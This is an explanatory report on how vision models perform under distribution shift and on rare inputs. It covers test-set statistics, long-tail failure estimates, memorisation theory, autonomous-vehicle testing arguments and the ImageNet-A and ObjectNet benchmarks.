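# How vision models handle unusual images and new datasets

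## What a test score says about a vision model in use

A vision model is a computer program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and returns an answer about what the image shows. Developers judge these models by their accuracy on a test set, a collection of images with known correct answers that the model was not trained on. A model can do very well on its test set and still fail on photographs from another source, or on real but rare scenes, such as a lorry lying on its side across a motorway. Researchers study such failures under the names robustness and distribution shift. The failures are less surprising given that a test score measures something much narrower than general skill at seeing.

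### Classifiers, detectors and vision-language models

The simplest vision model is the image classifier. It has a fixed list of classes, computes a score for each class from the image, and answers with the highest-scoring class. Its accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly. A classifier cannot answer outside its list, so if the only classes are cat and dog, it will label a picture of a horse as one or the other.

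An object detector has to find things as well as name them. Driving systems, for example, use detectors to find pedestrians and other vehicles. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), a report on a vision model from Meta, defines the task as providing a bounding box for every instance of the categories on a list. A detector can miss an object, misplace the box, get the name wrong or detect something that isn't there, so a single accuracy figure isn't enough. Evaluators measure recall (what share of the objects present the detector found) and precision (what share of its detections were correct).

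Vision-language models connect images with text, and the name covers two different designs. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) has examples of both. In a contrastive model such as CLIP, one network turns images into vectors, another turns text into vectors, and training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together. In a multimodal language model, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a small network called the projector converts them into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes a reply in ordinary sentences. Chat assistants that accept photographs work this second way. Because the model can reply with any text, an evaluator measuring accuracy must decide how to word the question and which replies to count as correct, so two evaluators can get different figures from the same model.

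### Training sets, test sets and ImageNet

Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels on a large set of examples, the training set. Matching those labels doesn't by itself show that the network can label new images correctly. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that a program that merely stored every training image with its label would score 100% on the training set but would have to guess at every new image. Developers therefore keep some images out of training and use them for testing. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

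For image classification, the standard data come from ImageNet, which began in 2009 as an attempt to collect verified photographs for most English nouns. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the part that nearly all later work uses, a fixed subset of 1,000 classes for an annual competition. Since 2012 this subset has had 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images (exactly 50 per class) and 100,000 test images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) explains that most researchers report accuracy on the validation images because the organisers keep the test labels secret. This is a little confusing, because "validation" normally means the images on which developers tune their settings. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) avoids the problem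 by setting aside 50,000 training images for tuning and keeping the official validation images for the final test.

To find pictures for each ImageNet class, the ImageNet team queried image search engines with the class name, its synonyms, and translations into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then voted on whether each picture showed the class, and the team kept only pictures with a convincing majority. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found 5 wrong labels. The validation and test images came from the same round of collection, and the team divided them at random.

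In statistics, a distribution describes how likely a source is to produce each combination of image and correct label. ImageNet's source is the process just described, which depended on what people had put online by then, what a search engine returned for a noun, and what most voters recognised. A photograph was unlikely to be included if voters could not agree on the object in it, even though their instructions encouraged them to accept cluttered scenes and partly hidden objects.

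### How developers use pretrained models

Many current systems start from a model pretrained on a very large general image collection rather than from ImageNet, and developers use that model as it is or adapt it to their own task. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained at OpenAI on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). In each training step, the model receives N images and N texts and predicts which of the N × N possible pairs are real. DINOv3 learns from images without captions or labels.

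One way to use such a model is zero-shot classification, which needs no training on the task's own examples. The developer puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The image encoder does the same for the picture, and the model picks the class whose vector points in the direction closest to the picture's. The wording affects accuracy. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by using the sentence instead of the bare class name. A bare name can also be ambiguous, as with "crane", since ImageNet has one class for the machine and another for the bird.

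If the developer has labelled examples, they can train a linear classifier on frozen features, which takes little compute. The pretrained network stays unchanged and turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. Training sets only the weights of one final layer, which scores each class by a weighted sum of those numbers. *MoE-ViE* (2026) reports ImageNet results from this method for five large networks, ranging from 86.39% to 88.85%. Freezing the network also works for detection. Siméoni and colleagues trained a detection component with 100 million parameters on top of a frozen network with 7 billion.

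Fine-tuning continues training the network itself on the task's labelled images. This takes more computation and can overwrite some of what the network learned from the broader collection.

In all three cases, the developer ends up with a model and a score on some test set. As Radford and colleagues note, that score measures the model's performance on a task for a specific distribution of data.

### What the score guarantees

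Let *f* be the model and *P* the distribution that the test images come from. The quantity of interest is the expected error on *P*, the probability that the model errs on a fresh image *x* with correct label *y*:

$$\mathrm{err}_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\mathbf{1}(f(x)\neq y)$$

Here **1**( ) equals 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. Nobody can measure err directly, since that would take every image *P* could produce. But if the test set is a random sample of *n* images from *P*, the share of them the model gets wrong is an unbiased estimate of err, with standard error √(err(1 − err)/*n*).

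Suppose a model labels 45,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images correctly, which is 90%. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50,000), or about 0.00134. A 95% interval is ±1.96 standard errors, or about ±0.26 percentage points, so the accuracy on *P* plausibly lies between 89.74% and 90.26%. The true uncertainty is slightly smaller because ImageNet has exactly 50 validation images per class. Halving the interval would take four times as many images.

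This calculation relies on an approximation for large samples, but Hoeffding's inequality, which Dive into Deep Learning also sets out, gives a guarantee without it. Whatever *P* is, the probability that the measured error misses the true one by *t* or more in a given direction is at most exp(−2*nt*²). For 50,000 images and a 5% risk, that allows a gap of about 0.55 points. The uncertainty is much larger for a single class. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a model that scores 90% on one class has an interval of roughly ±8 points.

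Both results assume that the developers chose the model before running it on the test images. But since 2012, teams have compared models on the same 50,000 images and built on the ones that did well, so a little information about the test set leaks into each new generation of models. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting. Measuring how much it has inflated ImageNet scores requires a fresh test set.

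Even with a perfectly untouched test set, the guarantee covers *P* and nothing else.

### When the model meets a different distribution

A phone app or a car's camera produces images with a distribution of its own. Call it *Q*. What the users experience is

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\mathbf{1}(f(x)\neq y)$$

Accuracy on *P* and accuracy on *Q* use the same model and the same definition of a mistake, but they average over different images. Any difference between *P* and *Q* is a distribution shift. In-distribution accuracy is measured on held-out images from the training source, and shifted accuracy is measured on a dataset from a different source. A larger sample from *P* narrows the interval around in-distribution accuracy but provides no information about shifted accuracy.

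Predicting a vision model's performance in use from its test score requires some assumption about how the test data relate to the data it will encounter. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an extreme example in which the images stay the same but every "cat" label becomes "dog" and vice versa. Nothing in the images could reveal the change. Researchers therefore classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes and which stays fixed, using the fact that the joint probability of an image *x* and its label *y* can be factored in two ways, *P(x, y)* = *P(x)P(y|x)* = *P(y)P(x|y)*.

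In covariate shift, the distribution of images, *P(x)*, changes, but the correct label for a given image, *P(y|x)*, does not. The textbook's example is a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons of them. In label shift, the classes become more or less common, so *P(y)* changes, but the pictures within each class look as they did before. A model tested on equal numbers of images from each of 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet's validation set, will meet some label shift in use, because people do not photograph 1,000 kinds of thing equally often. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also counts the arrival of a new class as label shift. This case is harder because a classifier with a fixed list of classes gets every image of the new class wrong.

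Concept shift means that *P(y|x)* itself changes, so the same picture now has a different correct label. For example, the correct label for a photograph of a soft drink can be "soda" in one U.S. state and "pop" in another. Something similar happens when two teams of annotators disagree about which objects are cups and which are mugs.

Subpopulation shift keeps the same kinds of image but changes their proportions. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) represents the distribution as a mixture of groups whose weights change from α₁, α₂, … to β₁, β₂, … Suppose a pedestrian classifier errs on 5% of daytime images and 40% of night images. If 1% of the test images show night scenes, the measured error is 5.35%. In a car that does 30% of its driving at night, the same model has an error of 15.5%, even though the test set included both kinds of image.

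Under covariate shift, one can still estimate the error on *Q* from the test set by weighting each image by *q(x)/p(x)*, its probability under *Q* divided by its probability under *P*. In the example, every night picture counts 30 times and every daytime picture about 0.71 times, which gives a weighted average error of 15.5%. This works only if every image that can occur under *Q* can also occur under *P*. If *P* included no night pictures, their weight would be infinite and the method would fail.

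In the ordinary set-up, the training images come from *P*, as the test images do, so a model that works at night without having been trained on night pictures is extrapolating, which means staying accurate on inputs unlike its training data. If the training data did include similar pictures, the model succeeds because of coverage. With a pretrained model, the two are hard to tell apart from outside, because night scenes may be absent from the test set but common among the 400 million web images used for training.

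A second way to sort shifts is by how the images came about. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) defines a shift as natural if the dataset uses only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness. Synthetic shifts include added noise, blur, simulated fog and repainting in another artistic style. They are precise, and researchers can apply them to any picture. Natural shifts include a new dataset with the same classes, or neighbouring frames of a video. This division is separate from the earlier one. A photograph taken in real fog and a clear photograph with fog added by software can both be covariate shift, but only the first is a natural shift. "Natural" refers only to the pixels, so a set of unmodified photographs still counts as a natural shift even if collectors kept them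 because a model had failed on them.

### Three ways a high score can mislead

The most familiar way a test score can mislead is that the source of images changes, so that the score applies to *P* but users' images come from *Q*. A score can also mislead when the source stays the same, if the failures are on inputs too rare to move the average much. If one kind of picture makes up 0.1% of *P*, a model that gets every such picture wrong loses 0.1 points, well inside the ±0.26 interval. Rarity offers no protection when an attacker chooses the input. The attacker can search for a small change to the pixels that makes the model err, called an adversarial perturbation, and present the altered image every time.

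A change of data source, rare failures and deliberate attacks each call for a different measurement. The effect of a change of source is err_Q − err_P, the average error on the new source minus the average error on the original one. Rare failures are part of a single average, to which each kind of input contributes its frequency multiplied by the error rate on it. For attacks, the measure is the worst-case error rate, when every input carries the most damaging change the attacker is allowed to make. A model can lose almost no accuracy when the camera changes and still fail on an image altered in a way no person would notice.

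## The long tail: rare inputs and their share of failures

A single rare kind of photograph has little effect on a vision system's overall accuracy because it seldom appears. But there are many rare kinds, and together they make up a significant share of the system's inputs. These rare kinds are called the long tail because of their shape on a graph. When kinds of input are ordered from most to least common and plotted by how often they appear, the rare ones form a low strip extending far to the right of a few tall bars.

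Researchers often model the frequencies of different kinds of input with a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. With 50,000 kinds, the 100 most common would account for about 46% of all inputs. The other 49,900 would make up the remaining 54%, each with a frequency below 0.1%.

Even when *P* and *Q* are identical, the tail exists, and a model can fail on most of the rare kinds of input. A distribution shift can make this worse by making a rare kind common.

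### Rare classes and rare conditions

Some object classes are themselves rare. In *Capturing long-tail distributions of object subcategories*, Zhu, Anguelov and Ramanan (2014) counted the objects in SUN, a collection of scene photographs, and found that windows and people were common while coffins and ziggurats were rare. Gupta, Dollár and Girshick kept this natural imbalance in *LVIS*, a dataset for finding and outlining objects, so many of its more than 1,000 categories have few training examples.

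In *The Devil is in the Tails*, Van Horn and Perona (2017) measured how a species' rarity in the training data affects accuracy, using bird photographs from eBird, a site where birdwatchers record sightings. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet on 1,000 species and tested it on 30 images per species, taken by 30 different photographers where possible. With 10 training images per species, it identified 33.2% of the birds correctly. They then increased the training images for ten of the species to 10,000 each and left the other 990 species with 10. Accuracy reached 94.7% on those ten species but rose only to 34.8% on the others.

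In Van Horn and Perona's experiments with equal numbers of images per species, each tenfold cut in images at least doubled the error rate. Collecting more images to reduce these errors is slow. A few thousand birdwatchers took about a year to gather the eBird photographs, and Van Horn and Perona estimated that reaching 10,000 images for each of the 2,000 most photographed species would take 100 years.

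Collecting equal numbers of images for each class, as the ImageNet team did, keeps any class from being rare in a test, but conditions within a common class can still be rare. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that most people in photographs are standing, but people can also take many unusual poses. Buses appear from the front, from the side and at an angle, and occasionally a bus is articulated, with two sections. When Zhu and colleagues counted which parts of each bus or person were visible in a standard detection dataset, a few patterns were common and many others were rare. Rare conditions are also harder to count than rare classes, because annotators label a picture "bus" and seldom note that the bus is articulated or half hidden by a tree.

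### How a small share of inputs can cause most failures

Take an invented system for which 99.9% of inputs are ordinary and 0.1% are rare.

| Inputs | Share of all inputs | Error rate | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.01% | about 100 |
| Rare | 0.1% | 20% | 200 |
| All | 100% | 0.03% | about 300 |

The system's accuracy is 99.97%, and rare inputs cause two thirds of its failures. Halving the error rate on rare inputs would prevent a third of all failures, compared with a sixth for ordinary inputs.

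A random test set of 50,000 images would contain about 50 rare ones. The system should make about 15 mistakes in total, 10 of them on rare images. If an update doubled the error rate on rare inputs to 40%, accuracy would fall to 99.95% and the expected number of mistakes would rise to 25. Chance alone moves such counts by four or five in either direction, so the test could easily understate the damage. The test is even less informative about particular kinds of rare input. If the 50 rare images belong to 50 different kinds, there is only one image of each, which is too few to tell whether the model gets that kind right nearly always or only half the time.

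### Estimating what a sample has missed

A sample gives some information about the inputs missing from it. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will be of an unseen kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the sample size. Suppose an engineer sorts 50,000 randomly chosen road images into kinds of scene and finds 400 kinds that appear only once. The chance that the next image shows a new kind is about 400/50,000, or 0.8%. Among a million more images, about 8,000 would show kinds of scene missing from the original collection.

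A kind with frequency α appears exactly once in *n* draws with probability *n*α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. The probability that it is absent from all *n* draws and then appears on the next is α(1 − α)ⁿ. After the first expression is divided by *n*, the two differ only by a factor of 1 − α, which is almost 1 for anything rare. Summing over all kinds gives the estimate that the probability of the next draw being a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by *n*.

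The estimate of how often new kinds of image will appear requires independent draws from an unchanging source, so consecutive frames of one video are unsuitable. It also depends on how finely the engineer sorts the images, since splitting "person with umbrella" by umbrella colour produces more kinds seen only once. The estimate doesn't indicate what the new kinds will be or whether the model will fail on them.

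The simplest way to bound the failure rate of a system that hasn't failed in testing is the rule of three. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*), which drops below 5% once *np* passes 3. So after *n* trials with no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If a model made no errors on the 50 rare images in the example, we could conclude only that its error rate on rare images is below about 6%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 300 rare images with no errors, and a random sample would need 300,000 images to contain that many.

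Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher, a developer would need about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death, and more if anyone died. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require data from about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. Injuries are much more frequent, so a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate a low injury rate.

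In 2016 the website Driverless Future objected to RAND's figure of 275 million miles, arguing that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths. That change raises the requirement only slightly, to 291 million miles. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, raised a more serious problem. Each software update may invalidate the miles driven before it, and so may each change in the surroundings. The rate for human drivers is also hard to determine. A larger fleet doesn't solve this. Ten thousand cars could cover 275 million miles in about seven weeks, but only if the developer left the software unchanged throughout. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* defended the calculation as a check under the most favorable assumptions, since a safety claim that fails even then is far too optimistic. This contributor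 preferred to ask how much the driving adds to evidence that developers already hold before road tests begin. It therefore seems fairer to read 275 million as the mileage needed to prove safety from mileage alone.

### Why fixing failures one by one can stop paying

Developers of autonomous vehicles also drive test miles to find and fix failures. In the abstract *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman describes this as a drive/fail/fix process and warns that it might never make the vehicles acceptably safe if the real world's surprises have a heavy tail.

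Two hypothetical cars each fail once per million miles. Car A has 10 types of failure, each occurring once in 10 million miles, while Car B has 10,000 types, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. Engineers drive each car 100 million miles, see about 100 failures in each, and permanently fix every type they see. Each of Car A's types occurs about ten times, so almost none remain after the fixes. Car B's failures are nearly all of different types, so about 9,900 types remain. Its failure rate falls by about 1%, and repeating the process for another 100 million miles would lower it by about another 1%.

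The argument holds only if failures are spread thinly over many types, which developers can check in their own records. The car resembles A if the same problems keep recurring, in which case fixing them helps, and B if nearly every failure is new. For example, if a car has 100 failures in 100 million miles, each of a different type, the Good–Turing estimate is that it will meet a new type about once per million miles. That is as often as it failed before the repairs.

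Koopman's argument that real cars resemble B relies more on examples than on counts. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay Koopman published in 2026, points out that a scene can be rare even when everything in it is common. A car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then go, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. Pedestrians, poles and stop signs are all common in training data, but the number of ways to combine common things is enormous. Koopman adds that the world keeps changing, and that retraining on a failure may not fix it, citing a report on robotaxis and school buses.

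One of Koopman's definitions makes the claim harder to test than it should be. It counts any mistake not caused by faulty equipment as an edge case, on the grounds that the training data must have under-represented the situation. Under that definition, nobody could discover that a car often fails on common scenes. Defining the tail by frequency, as this report does, leaves that possibility open.

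The ceiling also depends on each fix curing only the failure that prompted it. If a fix for one oddly placed stop sign also helps with fifty others, Car B improves much faster than calculated. Koopman concludes that catching enough rare cases for people to accept the remaining risk is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

### Whether a model must memorise its rare examples

Neural networks commonly fit nearly all their training images, including odd and mislabelled ones. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued that this is necessary for good accuracy on long-tailed data, although textbooks had long treated it as a fault.

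Feldman defines memorisation in terms of labels. An image's memorisation score is the probability that a model labels it correctly when the image is in the training set, minus the probability when it is left out, estimated by training the model many times each way. A high score means that the model could not have learned the label from the other images.

The theory rests on three assumptions. First, the data are a mixture of many small groups, called subpopulations, whose frequencies have a long tail. Second, the learner isn't given those frequencies, and for many subpopulations it cannot predict the label until it has seen an example. Third, learning the label of one example improves the model's predictions on the rest of that subpopulation, a condition Feldman calls coupling.

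Now consider a subpopulation with a single example among *n* training images. Its true frequency may be around 1/*n*, in which case it will return in use and is worth learning. Or it may be a freak that will hardly ever return. One example cannot distinguish them, so a learner that ignores freaks also ignores the useful cases. Feldman's main theorem, for the simplest version of the model, puts a price on this:

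$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of single examples labelled wrongly}]$$

Here opt is the lowest error that any learner could achieve, and τ₁ is the average true frequency of a subpopulation that has turned up exactly once:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Consider a Zipf distribution with 50,000 subpopulations and *n* = 50,000 training images. A subpopulation seen once in training has an expected frequency τ₁ of about 0.47/*n*, and about 17% of the training images are the only one from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on those images gets 90% of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. Even the best possible learner has an error of about 15%, because by Good–Turing about 17% of future images belong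 to subpopulations missing from the training set, and it gets 90% of its guesses on those wrong.

The extra error from not memorizing rare examples nearly vanishes if no subpopulations have frequencies near 1/*n*, meaning each is either common enough to appear many times or too rare to matter. A shorter tail also lowers the error. For 5,000 subpopulations instead of 50,000, Feldman calculated a best possible error of 11.3% with 10,000 training images and 1.8% with 50,000.

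Limits on memorisation should therefore hurt small groups most. In one of Feldman's examples, a training set has 50,000 images from one group of people or scenes and 10,000 from another, with 5,000 subpopulations in each. Capping memorisation scores at one half lowers accuracy by 1.5 points in the larger group and 3.5 points in the smaller. Developers limit memorisation when they compress a network to run on small devices or use training methods that protect the privacy of individual examples.

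Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on real images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. For ImageNet, they trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of the training images, and compared models that had seen a given image with models that had not. About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6, a difference of less than one point. This is weak support by itself, although the memorised images included mislabelled ones, which probably contribute nothing.

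Feldman and Zhang found better evidence by looking for memorised training images whose presence raised a model's chance of getting a particular test image right by at least 15 percentage points. They found such links for 1,462 ImageNet test images, or 2.92% of the set, and for 1,298 of those only one training image had so large an effect. The paired images usually looked alike. So memorising individual images helps on ImageNet, but on a modest part of the test set. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far the theory applies to other typical datasets.

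### What rare cases have in common

Koopman's ceiling and Feldman's theorem both apply less strongly if rare cases share structure, because learning about one case then helps with others. In 2014, for instance, Zhu and colleagues trained a separate template, a simple pattern detector, for each example of a car. Together the templates scored 25% on average precision, which combines precision and recall. When the researchers retrained each template on the 50 car images it matched best, the score rose to 42%. The templates trained on one image had picked up accidental details, such as a tree in front of the car, and training on similar images averaged these out.

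The bird experiment seems to point the other way, since 10,000 extra images of ten species did almost nothing for the other 990, and Van Horn and Perona concluded that transfer between classes was negligible. But when they raised 100 common species from 10 images each to 1,000, accuracy on 900 rare species went from 34% to 38.6%. With the common species excluded from the possible answers, it went from 35% to 50.9%. So the network had learned features that helped with rare birds, but a bias in its last step led it to label many of them as common species. Pretraining also matters, because a web-scale collection may include many photographs of a bird that is rare in eBird.

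Koopman's new combinations of ordinary things are a harder test. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) proved in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that a linear model can learn many features that each appear only once in training, and then handle new combinations of them. They also tested networks on adding up the digits in three handwritten images, with 9 the rarest digit in training. A network that processed each digit separately before combining the results did well on new combinations, while a network of the same family that took all three images as one input did much worse.

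That result supports the reply when the answer is built up from separate parts and the network has a suitable design. The stop sign in a worker's hand is a different sort of problem, because the correct action depends on how the person, the pole and the sign relate. A model may recognise all three perfectly and still go wrong.

Feldman's theory can accommodate much of this reply. Its subpopulations need not match human categories, since they depend on the features the network has learned. Better features merge several rare kinds of image into one less rare kind, which shortens the tail. The remaining disagreement is about how far this merging can go, an empirical question with different answers for birds, digits and road scenes.

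### Tail risk as a safety problem

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) made the long tail part of a research agenda for machine learning safety. It divides the field into four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment (building models that pursue human values), and external safety, which covers risks such as cyberattacks on the systems around a model. It lists rare events first under robustness, because a system that scores well on average can still cause a disaster when something unusual happens.

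The agenda's main visual example is the stop sign. A sign may be tilted, partly hidden or made of lights, and drivers should ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down or one printed on a shirt. The agenda argues that more data had not been enough by 2021, since models trained on internet data and petabytes of driving data still failed on rare road scenes. It also argues that matching human performance would not be enough, because the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 showed how badly groups of people cope with rare, extreme events. Requiring systems to do better than people is a stricter standard than Kalra and Paddock's comparison with human drivers, and it is easier to defend for systems whose failures could spread widely than for a single car.

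Hendrycks and colleagues discuss rare events together with "Black Swans", events outside all prior experience, but the two call for different evidence. Good–Turing and the rule of three apply to rare events from a stable source. They do not account for changes in the source, and some Black Swans are such changes.

Their proposed remedies start with testing. They recommend building benchmarks from unusual and extreme cases, including some that people find hard, and using simulation for scenes that cameras seldom record. Such a benchmark is not a random sample from *P*, so its score does not estimate average accuracy in use, but it contains enough rare cases to measure the error rate on them. Collecting 300 rare cases by chance would take 300,000 random images.

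## Test sets made of unusual images

Random sampling collects rare images too slowly to test a model on them, so researchers gather or make unusual images on purpose. Some search the web for photographs that a particular model gets wrong, some ask people to photograph ordinary objects in unusual ways, and some create images with a 3D renderer or an image generator. All of these methods have produced test sets on which good models scored badly. Whether a bad score means that a model fails on rare inputs depends on how the researchers chose the images.

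### ImageNet-A: photographs that fooled a reference model

ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), contains only photographs misclassified by ResNet-50, a convolutional network widely used at the time. Nobody altered the photographs, so the set is a natural shift. The word "adversarial" in the title refers to how the team selected the images.

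The team first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that confusing any two would be a glaring mistake, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. Confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier would be too minor an error. They avoided classes whose appearance had changed since 2012, such as the iPod, and classes that often appear in the background, such as valleys. They then downloaded photographs that users had labelled or tagged on sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where people post sightings of animals and plants.

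The team then filtered the photographs using two versions of ResNet-50, each of which classified ten crops of every photograph. One version had extra training on the 200 classes, and the other had only the usual ImageNet training but could answer only with those 200. The team deleted a photograph if any crop received the correct label, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Some mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, were far more common than others, so the team kept at most 15 examples of each. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the list of classes picked out clear images that showed only one of them, which left 7,500 photographs.

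The team started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. The ResNet-50 filter reduced these to 8,925, and the cap on repeated mistakes reduced them to 1,452. The students kept 80 of those and could have kept hundreds more with more time.

DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that was not used in the filtering, scored 2.16% on the finished set. Random guessing would score 0.5%, and ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. The team estimated that its own students would classify about 90% of the unusual pictures correctly.

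The filter guaranteed that ResNet-50 would do badly, so DenseNet's score is more informative. If DenseNet's mistakes had been unrelated to ResNet-50's, it would have scored about 90% on these photographs too. It scored near zero, so the two networks fail on largely the same ones.

The usual remedies of 2019 to 2021 made little difference. The best of several data augmentation methods raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to 7.3%. Pretraining it on about 14 million labelled images, roughly ten times as many as usual, raised accuracy to 11.41%. Fine-tuning on 80% of ImageNet-A left accuracy on the other 20% below 2%, which suggests that the photographs shared no single flaw that the network could learn to overcome. Changing the architecture helped more, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, reached 28.2%.

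### ObjectNet: ordinary objects in controlled disorder

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) made ObjectNet without using a model to choose the pictures. They had Mechanical Turk workers photograph objects with a mobile app, deliberately varying the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. This breaks the correlations found in web photographs, where a chair tends to be upright, seen from the front, and in a room where chairs belong.

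ObjectNet contains 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes (Borji, 2020, *ObjectNet Dataset*). Its licence forbids fine-tuning on it, so that it is used only for testing. On the shared classes, good models of the time scored about 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

Borji argued that part of this drop came from clutter rather than odd angles. ImageNet pictures often show one object close up, whereas ObjectNet pictures are cluttered, and Barbu and colleagues had tested the classifiers on whole images. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 images from the classes the two datasets share, then ran six networks on the boxes alone. Accuracy was about 20 to 30 percentage points higher than with the same code on whole images. For bananas, it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

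That gain overstates the correction, because Borji's code did worse on whole images than the original study had. Compared with the published ObjectNet scores, the boxes recovered only about 10 to 15 points. Even adding a generous 30 points to the original results would leave a gap of at least 15, a figure that *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) repeats. Clutter therefore accounts for only part of the drop.

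Some of the remaining errors come from problems with the test set. Borji found images with wrong labels, objects hidden by the hand holding them, and a few objects that people could hardly recognise. Barbu and colleagues reported human accuracy of about 95%, but this came from a pilot study in which people named the objects in a scene, which is a different task from labelling one object out of context. The set is also limited to indoor objects that many people own and can move, and that are not too large, small, fragile or dangerous.

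### Current scores, and what they say about rare inputs

In the DINOv3 report, Siméoni and colleagues tested several large pretrained networks by training a linear classifier on ImageNet and then running it on these sets. Perception Encoder, another model from Meta, learned from images paired with text.

| Test set | Result when the set appeared | Perception Encoder (2025) | DINOv3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
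| ImageNet-A | 2.16% (DenseNet-121) | 89.0% | 86.9% |
| ObjectNet | 40 to 45 points below ImageNet | 80.2% | 79.0% |

On ImageNet-A, the better model roughly matches the students' estimated 90%. Both models trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, and their training images may well include pictures like those in ImageNet-A.

Results on ImageNet-A don't show that vision models can now handle rare inputs, because the dataset isn't a sample of rare inputs. Its filter selects pictures that are hard for ResNet-50, which need not be rare. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 (11%) passed the filter. A few of those probably had wrong labels or no visible dragonfly, but photographs that fooled both versions of ResNet-50 on all ten crops were still fairly common on iNaturalist.

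Filtering also makes the reference model look worse than it is compared with other models. Suppose two models each get 10% of a large collection of photographs wrong and share half of their mistakes. On a test set made of the first model's mistakes, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 50%. If the second model does the filtering instead, the scores swap, although the models are equally accurate. So part of the rise from 2% to 89% may be because newer networks make different mistakes from ResNet-50. This can't explain the whole rise, because a model has to be good at recognising objects to score 89% on any test set with 200 classes.

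ImageNet-A is a sample of images that a network design from 2015 gets wrong. Once a new model classifies most of them correctly, the set provides very little information about the rare inputs on which that model still fails. To find out where Perception Encoder fails, an evaluator would have to select images that Perception Encoder itself gets wrong.

ObjectNet has aged better because its pictures weren't selected using a model. However, its designers decided how often each rotation and background appears, so it is a weak sample of the long tail. Researchers can use it to measure a model's error rate on, for instance, chairs lying on their sides, but to estimate failures in use they also need to know how often chairs lie on their sides. ImageNet-A can't be used to measure even the error rate, because its creators removed the pictures that ResNet-50 got right.

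### Backgrounds and other spurious cues

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate pictures and described several recurring mistakes. Networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and dumpsters with garbage trucks. They also applied categories too broadly, for example by labeling bicycles and even circles as tricycles. Their predictions for different pictures of a swimming alligator included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

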